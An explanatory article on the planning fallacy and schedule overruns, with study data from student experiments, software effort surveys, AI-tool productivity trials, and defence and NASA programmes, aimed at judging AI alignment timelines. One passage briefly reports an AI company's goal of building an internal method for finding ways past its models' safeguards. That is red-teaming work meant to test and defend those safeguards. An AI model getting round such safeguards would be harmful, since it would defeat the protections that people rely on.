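# The planning fallacy and schedule overruns in research and development, and what they imply for AI alignment timelines

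## What is the planning fallacy, and how is a schedule overrun measured?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar past projects did, even when the planner knows their record. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and researchers in project management use it to explain why so many railways, public buildings and computer systems are finished late. A schedule overrun is the time a project takes beyond its estimate. A project can overrun without the planning fallacy, as when a flood delays work that was sensibly forecast, and a planner who ignored the record can still finish on time by luck.

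An alignment agenda is a research programme, with its own methods and goal, meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably act as intended. Its duration matters because the results may arrive after the AI systems that need them are already in use. Research teams also choose their work partly by how soon they expect it to produce useful results. For example, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a team studying the inner workings of models at the AI company Anthropic had shifted from a long-term agenda towards work likely to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

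### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that they published as a paper in 1979. They wrote that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after repeatedly missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this. But people often underestimate even when doing so carries a penalty, so Kahneman and Tversky looked for a further cause in the information people use.

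Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the plan and the known difficulties, while distributional information describes how similar cases turned out. Psychologists now call forecasting from singular information the inside view and forecasting from distributional information the outside view. The original terms were "internal" and "external" approach. Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners tend to take the inside view and neglect the record of similar projects, especially when they know their own project intimately or think it unusual.

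The inside view errs toward early dates because a project finishes on time only if many things go right. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good enough. If there are ten such possible hitches, each independent and with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Padding the estimate seldom corrects the error, because the padded figure stays too close to the original, an effect known as anchoring.

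The outside view doesn't require a list of possible hitches. As the planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2021) points out in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, the durations of earlier projects already reflect whatever went wrong on them, including obstacles that no planner could have foreseen. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that distributional information offers some protection against completely unrealistic forecasts but doesn't guarantee accurate ones, and that hardly any of it exists for some questions, such as when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia.

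### What the student experiments found

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports the classic tests, five studies with university students. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Each student gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

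| Prediction | Predicted days (mean) | Actual days (mean) | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

About half the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages cover only 33 of them because four had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real gap was wider.

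The researchers' next study, with 104 participants, tested whether the students had made optimistic predictions just to look diligent. The researchers told only some participants that they would compare predictions with results. Both groups were equally optimistic. On average, participants predicted that they would finish their academic tasks in 5.8 days, but they took 10.7. They had put their chances of meeting their predictions at 74%, but finished only 37% of the tasks within the predicted time.

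People know that they often finish late, but they seem to make little use of this knowledge when they predict. Students in a classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, an average of 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the task and 1% concerned past problems. Another experiment gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. Some first recalled when they usually finished such assignments (about a day before the deadline) and were told to keep this in mind. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, barely more accurate than a control group that predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The bias vanished only among students who also had to write a plausible story in which they finished this particular exercise at their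 usual time; they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

The way people explain earlier failures may be part of the reason. Students who finished late attributed the delay to temporary causes specific to that occasion, which give no reason to change the next forecast.

Observers were less optimistic than the students but no more accurate. They predicted that students in the control group would take 8.5 days on average. The actual average was 6.8 days, and the observers overestimated it by more than the students had underestimated it. The students would also have been too pessimistic if they had relied only on their memory of past assignments, so the accuracy of an outside view depends on the record it is based on.

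The evidence above concerns students with small tasks and, mostly, little at stake. *Backward planning*, a later experimental paper, cites studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Flyvbjerg still regards it as an open question how far the laboratory results apply to real project management.

### The overrun ratio, and three ways to summarise it

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that projects in quite different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by absolute cost. The same holds for time. The overrun ratio is the actual duration divided by the estimated duration, so a ratio of 1.5 means the project took 50% longer than estimated. For the thesis students, the ratio was 55.5 / 33.9 = 1.64, an overrun of 64%.

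That study measured time from the day of the telephone call, late in a year-long project. If the students had already worked for 200 days by then, the same delay measured from the start of the thesis would give a ratio of 255.5 / 233.9, or 1.09. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know when the measurement began could draw the wrong lesson from either.

Accurate summaries of the same projects can give different impressions of how late they ran. Suppose five projects, each estimated at 10 months, take 9, 10, 10, 12 and 19 months. The mean overrun ratio is 1.2, so the projects ran 20% over on average. The median (the middle value) is 1.0, so the typical project finished on time. Two of the five, or 40%, finished late.

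In real data, too, the mean overrun can be well above the median. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning*, a paper from the Project Production Institute, reports a mean schedule overrun of 17% and a median of 0% for 437 pipeline projects, so at least half finished on schedule or early. The paper points to three projects with extreme delays, but with a standard deviation of 39.9 percentage points, those three can account for at most about 3.5 of the 17 points, and a larger group of late projects must account for the rest. Costs in public-sector computing follow a similar pattern. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that the typical project had no cost overrun (though it took 24% longer than expected), while 18% of projects exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter.

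Which summary to use depends on the decision. A project has a 50% chance of finishing within the duration planners call P50, and an 80% chance of finishing within P80. On the pipeline figures, a P50 estimate needs no correction, but an owner who must plan for hundreds of pipelines together needs to allow for roughly the extra 17%. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a report published by the British government, similarly observes that common forecasting methods get the median or the most likely value about right, but large overruns still occur. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning* also describes an ammonia plant whose planners widened their ranges and used durations from completed projects, which left their P50 about the same but increased their P80 by about 40%.

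### Bias and scatter

Estimates are biased when their errors don't average zero. A multiplier can remove bias but not scatter, which is the spread of individual errors around their average. Multiplying the estimates for the five projects by 1.2 raises each to 12 months and changes the errors to −3, −2, −2, 0 and +7 months, which average zero. The last project is still seven months late, and three others now have two or three idle months in their plans.

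Statisticians put this as a sum:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

For the five original estimates, the squared error is 17.2 squared months, of which bias contributes 4 and scatter 13.2, so the multiplier removes less than a quarter of the error. For the pipelines, bias contributes 17² = 289 and scatter 39.9² = 1,592, so even a perfect correction of the average would remove only about 15% of the squared error.

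Buehler and colleagues found the same thing. The students who wrote a story about finishing at their usual time showed almost no bias, but their predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days in one direction or the other, compared with 1.8 days in the control group. Some had become too pessimistic, which offset the errors of those who were still too optimistic.

Biased forecasts can still be informative. In the thesis study, predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. That is a good reason to correct an estimate rather than discard it. Better information can also reduce scatter, which a multiplier cannot do. *Improving the accuracy of project schedules* describes an experiment in which planners underestimated less when given either a detailed specification or the average duration of similar past projects. Only the past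 durations made their estimates more accurate, because the specification led to large errors in both directions.

### Which estimate counts

Large projects produce several estimates, and the measured overrun depends on which one is used. Suppose a team estimates 24 months in its proposal, gets approval for a 30-month plan, revises the plan to 42 months when trouble appears, and finishes in 45. The overrun ratio is 1.88 against the first estimate, 1.5 against the approved baseline and 1.07 against the revised baseline. An organisation that resets its baselines often enough can therefore report small overruns even on projects that finish much later than first estimated.

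The Sydney Opera House is the famous example of a cost overrun. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, put the overrun at 1,400%, a world record. They also quote the architect's son, Kim Utzon, who said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one, so the real overrun was only 100%. Estimates made later in a project are usually more accurate but still biased. The same article cites a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, in which the typical first estimate was less than half the final cost and managers kept underestimating at every later stage.

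A date in a schedule may be an estimate, a target or a promise. An estimate is a prediction of when the work will finish. A target is a date that someone wants to hit, and a manager may set it tight on purpose. A promise is a commitment to somebody else, usually with a penalty for breaking it. The distinction mattered in the second of the 1994 studies: among students with an external deadline, 81% met the deadline, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

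Treating a target date as an estimate can make a forecast seem more optimistic or more pessimistic than it was. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways past its models' safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to at least match the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October, after about 72% of the allotted time. But it had stated only "moderate confidence" of succeeding and gave no P50 date, so we can't tell from the early finish whether its forecast was too pessimistic.

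### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Managers who miss a schedule tend to blame complexity, unexpected ground conditions or other bad luck. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that these cause delays but ask why planners, on average, fail to allow for them. A planner who gives an honest median estimate will still have a positive mean overrun if a few projects run very late, so the pipeline figures alone do not show that planners were at fault. Two explanations for the failure to allow for delays dominate the literature.

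An honestly optimistic planner believes the date, while a planner engaged in strategic misrepresentation deliberately understates cost or time to win approval or funding. A local government competing for state money, for example, knows more about its project than the state does and gains by playing down the risks. Its consultants have a similar incentive because they want to be hired again. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

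Optimism and misrepresentation both predict low estimates and late projects, so telling them apart takes more than overrun statistics. If planners privately hold a higher estimate than the one they publish, as Kim Utzon alleged about the opera house, that points to misrepresentation. If planners are merely optimistic, their estimates should stay low even when they have nothing to gain from a low number or would be penalized for a wrong one. The evidence for optimism is fairly good on this point, since the students did not become more cautious when they learned that researchers would check their accuracy. If planners misrepresent, overruns should grow with the competition for funds and shrink when somebody holds forecasters accountable.

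When surveyed, forecasters name strategic misrepresentation, scope changes and bad weather as causes of their errors, but do not name optimism as a main cause. Psychologists reply that people cannot see their own optimism. This is plausible, but if they are right, the survey cannot test whether optimism is a main cause.

In a 2003 exchange with Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo in the *Harvard Business Review*, Flyvbjerg argued that overruns had stayed the same for too long to be honest mistakes, because experts would have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that experts learn in this way, and the students who explained away their late work give that doubt some support. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both cause overruns, and that the balance between them depends on the pressure on the planner. Optimism should dominate in small projects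 that no senior manager is watching, and misrepresentation in very large ones. Flyvbjerg presents these as propositions, and together they fit the cases better than either explanation does alone.

The difference matters because a reviewer can use past overruns to correct an optimist's estimate, but a planner who means to mislead, and who knows that the reviewer will multiply the figure by 1.5, can submit a lower one to offset the correction.

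## How accurate are expert estimates of software projects?

Jørgensen (2014) concluded in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* that software projects take on average about 30% more effort than their developers estimate, and that this has hardly changed since the 1980s. Effort here means hours of work, not calendar time. A manager who adds staff to meet a deadline may finish on time but exceed the effort estimate. A project can also finish late without using any extra hours if it has to wait months for a supplier.

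### What the surveys found

Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* covers ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. Between 60% and 80% of projects overran their effort estimate, their schedule or both, and the average overrun in effort or cost was 30–40%. Software costs mostly follow effort because most of the money goes on wages. Early finishes were rare. In the oldest survey, of 72 projects, 65% finished late and 4% early.

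None of the ten surveys used a random sample. Response rates were as low as 22.5%, and many answers came from managers, who may have played down their own overruns. So the 30–40% figure is rough, although several surveys in different countries came close to it.

A few studies measured both effort and calendar time. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, list three of them:

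| Sample | Average effort overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 72 projects in 23 organisations | 36% | 22% |
| 89 projects in 89 firms | 16% | 23% |
| 32 systems in 5 organisations | 25% | 22% |

The effort overruns differ by a factor of more than two, but the schedule overruns are almost the same. Three samples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a project that takes 30% more effort than estimated won't necessarily take 30% longer.

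### The disputed Standish figure

A better-known figure is much higher. It comes from the CHAOS report, a 1994 survey by the Standish Group, an American research firm, which people cite for an average cost overrun of either 189% or 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, traced the confusion to Standish's own publications. Standish wrote in one place that projects overran their estimates by 189%, and in another that they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. The two researchers recalculated the average from Standish's published distribution and got about 89%.

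Even 89% is more than twice what the other surveys found. The figure excludes the 16% of projects that Standish classed as successful, but including them as exactly on budget would only lower the average to roughly 70%. The sample is a more likely explanation for the gap. Standish had asked executives "to share failure stories", and its questionnaire seems to have had no option for projects that came in under budget. The firm declined to explain how it chose projects, saying that this would give its business away.

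Standish's later surveys reported overruns of 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. According to InfoQ, a news site for software developers, Standish's founder Jim Johnson attributed the first drop to real changes in how companies developed software. Jørgensen thinks instead that Standish's sample became more representative. Jørgensen's explanation is more convincing, since no other survey found such a rapid improvement.

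### Which number counts as the estimate

Some of the disagreement between studies arises because people use "estimate" to mean different things. In *Software effort estimation terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Møløkken-Østvold (2005) logged projects at a Norwegian software company and asked managers for the most likely effort on each. Many managers added a buffer for risk. Projects estimated without a buffer overran by 11% on average, while those with one used 8% less effort than estimated. With the buffers removed, the latter also overran by about 10%. The two groups of managers were about equally good at estimating, but one would have looked much better in a survey that didn't ask about buffers.

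The amount of work can also grow or shrink during a project. One project in the same company appeared to overrun its effort estimate by 50%, but the figure fell to 10% once the researchers allowed for functions added along the way. One of the researchers had worked on a project that would have counted as on time in a survey, though it met its fixed deadline only because the team cut back on testing.

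### Typical projects and extreme ones

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues gathered estimated and actual costs for 4,677 computing projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The worst case was a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, which alone accounts for about 7% of the sample's average overrun.

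Overruns and underruns were about equally common in this sample, which conflicts with the surveys. The estimates came from each project's final business case, when planners already knew a good deal, and some included a contingency of up to 15%. The sample may also make the industry's estimates look more accurate than they are, because only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached supplied data, and cancelled projects are missing.

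The large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Above some threshold x₀, the share of projects whose ratio exceeds x is

(x / x₀)^−(α − 1)

where a smaller α means more extreme cases. For cost, the researchers estimated α at 2.3 above a threshold of 2. Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the formula therefore puts 41% above four times and 12% above ten times. For calendar time, which they could measure on 962 projects, α was 3.3. Of the projects that took more than twice as long as estimated, about 20% would take more than four times as long and 2.5% more than ten times.

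This difference affects how reliable an average is. When α is below 3, the variance is infinite, and one disastrous new project can shift the mean of even a large sample. For schedule overruns, α is just above 3, so average delays are somewhat more stable than average cost overruns.

In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One in six was what they called a black swan, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. These projects alone add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Adding 27% to every budget would have corrected the average underestimate but not the wide variation between projects.

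*Cost and schedule overrun in Government IT projects*, a study of Danish projects completed between 2011 and 2018, reports much lower cost overruns and lower schedule overruns than earlier research, though projects still ran late on average.

Overruns on single programming tasks are skewed in the same way. In a dataset analysed in *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019), the median task took exactly as long as estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated time was 1.81. If a planner adds up accurate median estimates of one day for each of 100 tasks, the sum is 100 days, but the expected total at that ratio is 181 days.

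### Does the error shrink with smaller projects or later estimates?

The evidence on whether larger projects overrun more is mixed. In a Dutch survey that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, 55% of projects above 200 person-months overran by more than 10%, compared with 28% of all projects. The survey of 72 projects found overruns equally likely at every size. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found no significant difference in the tail of cost overruns between small, medium and large projects. Splitting a project up may help for other reasons, but these results don't show that small projects are safe from extreme overruns.

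*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) found that the range of uncertainty in software project estimates stayed nearly the same throughout a project. Managers often assume that estimates improve as a project goes on, an idea known as the cone of uncertainty. The paper is the main public test of this idea and uses records from Landmark Graphics, a software company whose teams revised their estimates as they worked. The records cover 121 completed projects and 882 estimates. On average, the 106 projects in the paper's analysis took twice as long as first estimated.

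The Landmark errors narrow as projects progress, but *Multiple estimates for the same project*, an analysis on the blog Shape of Code, points out that the narrowing is mathematically inevitable. No team estimates a total below the work it has already done, so the ratio of actual to estimated can't exceed 2 halfway through a project or 1.25 at 80%.

Suppose a team always thinks that half the true remaining time is left. On a 20-month project, it starts with an estimate of 10 months, so the ratio of actual to estimated total time is 2. At month 10 it expects 5 more months, for a total of 15 and a ratio of 1.33. At month 18 the ratio is 1.05. The forecasts of the total become more accurate, but the team is still wrong by a factor of two about the time left, which is what anyone waiting for the result wants to know.

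Teams also tend to revise their estimates too late. *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance* (Pluutus, 2026) examined about 7,500 maintenance tasks. Of the completed changes, 53.4% took more effort than first estimated, and 46.8% of all revisions came after the team had used up the current estimate. A simple alarm that went off when a task had used 75% of its estimated hours identified tasks at risk almost as well as a trained statistical model. These results come from one project, but the alarm needs only the hours estimated and the hours used, which most companies already record.

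### Ranges that are too narrow

Developers are overconfident in their estimates as well as optimistic about the work. According to Jørgensen's 2014 article, when developers are asked for a minimum and a maximum that should contain the actual effort 90% of the time, they give ranges that are systematically too narrow.

Narrow ranges can also distort the central estimate. A common planning method averages a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, giving the most likely value four times the weight of each of the others. With values of 80, 100 and 150 hours, the average is 105 hours. If the realistic maximum is 300 hours, the average should be 130.

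Jørgensen recommends basing an estimate's range on past errors instead of asking estimators for one. If nine in ten of a team's earlier tasks took between 0.8 and 2.5 times their estimates, a new estimate of 100 hours gets a range of 80 to 250 hours. This method applies the outside view to a range, so it works only if the new tasks resemble the old ones.

### What makes estimates better

Formal models have not clearly outperformed experts at estimating software effort. In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen found fifteen studies that compared the two. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. The results depended heavily on study design, and experts were more accurate in every experiment where the model had not been adjusted to the organisation using it. Models may be more useful for judging risk, since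 in one of the fifteen studies a simple regression predicted unexpected maintenance problems better than experienced maintainers did.

Checklists of commonly forgotten tasks and written records of similar projects improve accuracy, but few estimators seem to use such records. A 1991 study found that 83% of estimators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory relied mainly on informal comparison with earlier work, and only 4% on comparison with documented projects.

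Combining estimates also helps, as long as people make them independently. In planning poker, developers write down their estimates separately, reveal them at the same time, and discuss the differences. The average is usually more accurate than most individual estimates, and the discussion brings up tasks that only some of the group had thought of.

Irrelevant information makes estimates less accurate. Estimators who learn the client's budget or preferred deadline give figures too close to it, usually without noticing. Pluutus cites an experiment in which such anchors had a strong effect even when they came from a source with little credibility. Wording can also mislead estimators, as when a client asks what a "small and simple" project will cost. Researchers have found no reliable way to undo the effect afterwards, so Jørgensen advises keeping this information from estimators.

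Flexible methods, in which a team plans and delivers in short steps, may reduce effort overruns (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004). In one comparison of 42 projects, the average overrun was 9% with flexible methods and 29% with a fixed sequence of stages. But managers chose the methods themselves, so the projects may have differed in other ways.

### How choosing the lowest estimate creates an overrun

Selecting the lowest bid can produce low estimates even when no bidder is optimistic or misrepresents its estimate. Suppose a job will take 1,000 hours whoever does it, and three firms bid. Each firm is equally likely to estimate 800, 1,000 or 1,200 hours, independently of the others, so none of them is biased. The client picks the lowest bid.

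The chance that nobody bids 800 is (2/3)³, or 8/27, so the winning bid is 800 with a probability of 19/27. All three firms bid 1,200 with a probability of 1/27, which leaves 7/27 for a winning bid of 1,000. The average winning bid is

(19 × 800 + 7 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,200) / 27 ≈ 867 hours

The client should therefore expect the job to take 133 hours more than the winning bid. The winner overruns 70% of the time, although each firm underestimates only a third of its jobs. With ten bidders, the average winning bid falls to about 803 hours, and an overrun is almost certain.

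Economists call this the winner's curse. It also affects a manager who funds whichever of several internal plans promises the earliest finish. Asking planners to be more careful won't remove it unless their estimates also become less scattered, and the necessary correction grows with the number of plans considered.

Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, tested whether selection bias could explain overruns, using a statistical model and an experiment in which software professionals estimated tasks and then completed them. Selection bias could explain much of the overrun. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this but had other possible explanations, and few software providers were aware of the effect.

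Estimates for in-house projects, where competition on price is weaker, are not generally too low and are sometimes too high. Clients' selection of low bids would explain why contracted projects differ, but so would bidders deliberately quoting low to win contracts, and the comparison can't separate the two. It does count against the view that developers are equally optimistic wherever they work.

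### Estimating work done with AI tools

New tools make estimation harder because past experience no longer applies. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned whether AI could be used on each task.

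The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased their working time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning made less accurate forecasts than the developers, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these averages imply that developers expected to take 76 minutes with AI and actually took 119, an overrun ratio of 1.57. Yet the developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They misjudged the effect of the tool, and using it for many hours did not correct them. This is a good reason to adjust future estimates using recorded times rather than memory.

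The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools, in large projects that the developers already knew well. The choice of tasks may also have affected it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant described holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Lower pay also changed who signed up, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to measure. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15%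 cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the experiment.

If so, teams that use older records to correct their estimates could now overestimate. Suppose a team used to need 1.3 times its estimated hours. If AI cuts its working time by 18% and it keeps estimating as before, the right multiplier falls to 1.3 × 0.82, or about 1.07.

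## How late do defence and space development programmes run?

In an early study of weapon development, the average system took about 50% longer than planned, more than twice the average schedule overrun in the software samples. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, compared estimates with results for American fighters, bombers, transport aircraft and missiles. Ten systems had both an early estimate and an actual date for entering service. All ten were late, by about two years on average.

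### Ten weapon systems

The overrun ratios were 2.5, 2.0, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.54 and a median of 1.5. The typical system was therefore late, whereas in the pipeline data a minority of very late projects pulled the mean far above the median. The delays and ratios together imply original estimates of roughly two to six years.

Statisticians often measure the spread of ratios by their logarithms, because doubling and halving then count as errors of the same size in opposite directions. For these ten systems, the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is about 0.25. Since e^0.25 is about 1.28, roughly two thirds of systems should fall within a factor of 1.28 of the typical ratio, or between about 1.2 and 1.9, and seven of the ten did. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a new system estimated to take five years would have a P50 of about 7.5 years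 and a P80 of a little over nine.

Multiplying every estimate by 1.54 would have removed about 64% of the squared error, compared with about 15% for the pipelines. Marshall and Meckling stressed that substantial scatter would remain.

The sample contains only ten systems, the ones with usable dates. Even if it were random, the typical ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.8. Marshall and Meckling also chose dates that made the errors as small as was reasonably possible, so the true ratios were probably higher. Budget cuts don't explain the delays, since none of the ten programmes had its spending held below the original plan.

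Costs grew far more than schedules. Marshall and Meckling compared the earliest and latest estimates of production cost for 22 systems, including the ten above. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number of units built. The latest estimate averaged 2.4 times the earliest by one analyst's adjustments and 3.2 times by the other's, which is growth of 140% or 220%, against 54% for time. (Marshall and Meckling put the growth at "some 240 to 300 per cent", apparently confusing a ratio with an overrun, as Standish later did.) The comparison with schedules is loose because these are production costs, not development costs, but Marshall and Meckling found much the same pattern in development costs.

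They explained the difference partly by what the armed forces would tolerate. Contractors faced heavier penalties for missing performance requirements than for missing a date or a budget, so when a design ran into trouble, they usually missed the date or the budget. Spending more could also recover some of the lost time.

### Twelve years is a duration

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of them and puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years, measured from the start of a programme until some units can use the equipment. Headlines sometimes present this figure as the delay, as in Peck's *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), although the article itself quotes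 it correctly.

The average alone doesn't measure lateness. The 43 major programmes that had delivered took 132 months on average, and the 17 that hadn't were expected to take 149. The 12-year figure seems to describe only the undelivered programmes, because the average for all 60 would be about 11.4 years.

As of 2025, 24 of the 30 major programmes that had yet to deliver had pushed back their dates since their first full estimate. The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed carrier aircraft, is two and a half years late, according to Army Times. The newest version of the Navy's DDG 51 destroyer should become operational about three years late. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) also reports that follow-on ships of this type are 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 months a year earlier. The delay grew by 14 months in about 13 months, so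 the ships got no closer to delivery.

Official dates can also understate delays. GAO found that only two programmes had formally postponed delivery by about a year or more since its last review, compared with six the year before. But another eight had kept their delivery dates while postponing tests, production decisions or other steps that must come before delivery, and six more were still working out new dates. The Columbia-class submarine programme's official date for operational use has slipped by six months, but the programme estimates that the first boat will arrive at least 18 months later than the contract requires. GAO expects the 12-year average to rise, and its earlier findings on programmes that squeezed their remaining tests into less time also suggest that it will.

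### Does immature technology predict delay?

Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to rate how large an advance each of the 22 systems required. Cost growth rose with the rating:

| Technical advance sought | Systems | Mean cost ratio, first analyst | Mean cost ratio, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Individual programmes varied widely around these averages. Among the ten most ambitious systems, the first analyst's ratios ran from 1.0 to 14.7. Some of the low ratios came from programmes whose earliest surviving estimate was made late in development, when engineers knew much more. The experts may also have rated a system as more ambitious because they knew it had run into trouble.

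Marshall and Meckling wrote that schedule estimates, like cost estimates, were more accurate for less ambitious projects, but they didn't publish schedule figures broken down by ambition. The cost ratios can't be used as schedule multipliers, because a system that costs five times its estimate doesn't usually take five times as long.

Engineers now rate technology on a scale of readiness levels from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in use. GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. It accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult.

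The Pentagon has a fast track for programmes that should produce a prototype or field equipment within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes entered it, 18 of them with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Of the eight still on the track, seven still have immature technologies. Two such programmes, both for hypersonic missiles, have postponed their move to the next stage by at least a year. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

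This is reasonable evidence that immaturity predicts delay, but it doesn't show how much delay to expect, because GAO compares groups of programmes and individual cases without giving an average overrun for each readiness level. The F-15EX is also a new version of an old aircraft, so it was probably easier to build for other reasons too.

GAO recommended that fast-track programmes start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This should make programme schedules more reliable, but it might not deliver equipment any sooner, because part of the improvement would come from starting the schedule after the least predictable work was done. A forecast of when an idea will become a usable system has to include that earlier work.

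### Delays at NASA

GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment of the agency's major projects, covers 18 projects in development, each expected to cost more than $250 million. Their delays against their original baselines add up to 14 years, and five projects account for all of it. Another 12 have no reported delay, and one launched three months early. The mean delay is about nine months and the median is zero.

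The median is misleading here because most of the projects now on schedule still have years of work left. Of the four projects that finished during GAO's review, one, a space probe, was early, and the other three were 34 to 45 months late. One of the late projects was a radar satellite built with India. Its last three months of delay came from a launch failure on a separate Indian mission, which no plan for the satellite would have listed.

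The total can also change when projects leave the list, even if no project speeds up or slows down. Over the past year it grew by 11 months because two projects that had run ahead of schedule left the list, although the projects made up a month overall. When the four finished projects leave, the total will drop from 14 years to about 4.7 years if nothing else changes.

GAO's total excludes some of NASA's longest delays because the programme responsible for them never set a formal baseline. Under that programme, NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the space station, with target dates of April and August 2017 respectively. SpaceX reached its milestone in November 2020, 43 months late. Boeing's date had moved to autumn 2026, a delay of about nine years and more than five years after SpaceX.

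### Re-baselining and the James Webb Space Telescope

NASA sets a project's baseline after the preliminary design, with time in reserve and under a rule about how confident the agency must be. If costs or circumstances change enough, it sets a new one. Four current or recently finished projects have done this:

| Project | Original date | New baseline | Actual or latest date | Delay from original | Delay from new baseline |
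|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet supersonic aircraft | Jan 2022 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | 45 months | 12 months |
| Radar satellite with India | Sept 2022 | Oct 2024 | July 2025 | 34 months | 9 months |
| Orion crew capsule | Apr 2023 | May 2024 | Apr 2026 | 36 months | 23 months |
| Solar electric thrusters | Dec 2024 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2029 (expected) | 49 months | 3 months |

The average delay is 41 months from the original dates but only 12 months from the revised ones. GAO uses the original dates in its totals, which is the right way to judge how well NASA forecast these projects at the start. GAO's first reviews were less complete. One summary, *Government Accountability Office released NASA Assessments of Selected Large-Scale Projects*, reposted by the National Space Society, gives an average launch delay of 11 months for ten projects, measured from baselines only two or three years old.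 It notes that some projects' costs had already grown before the latest baseline.

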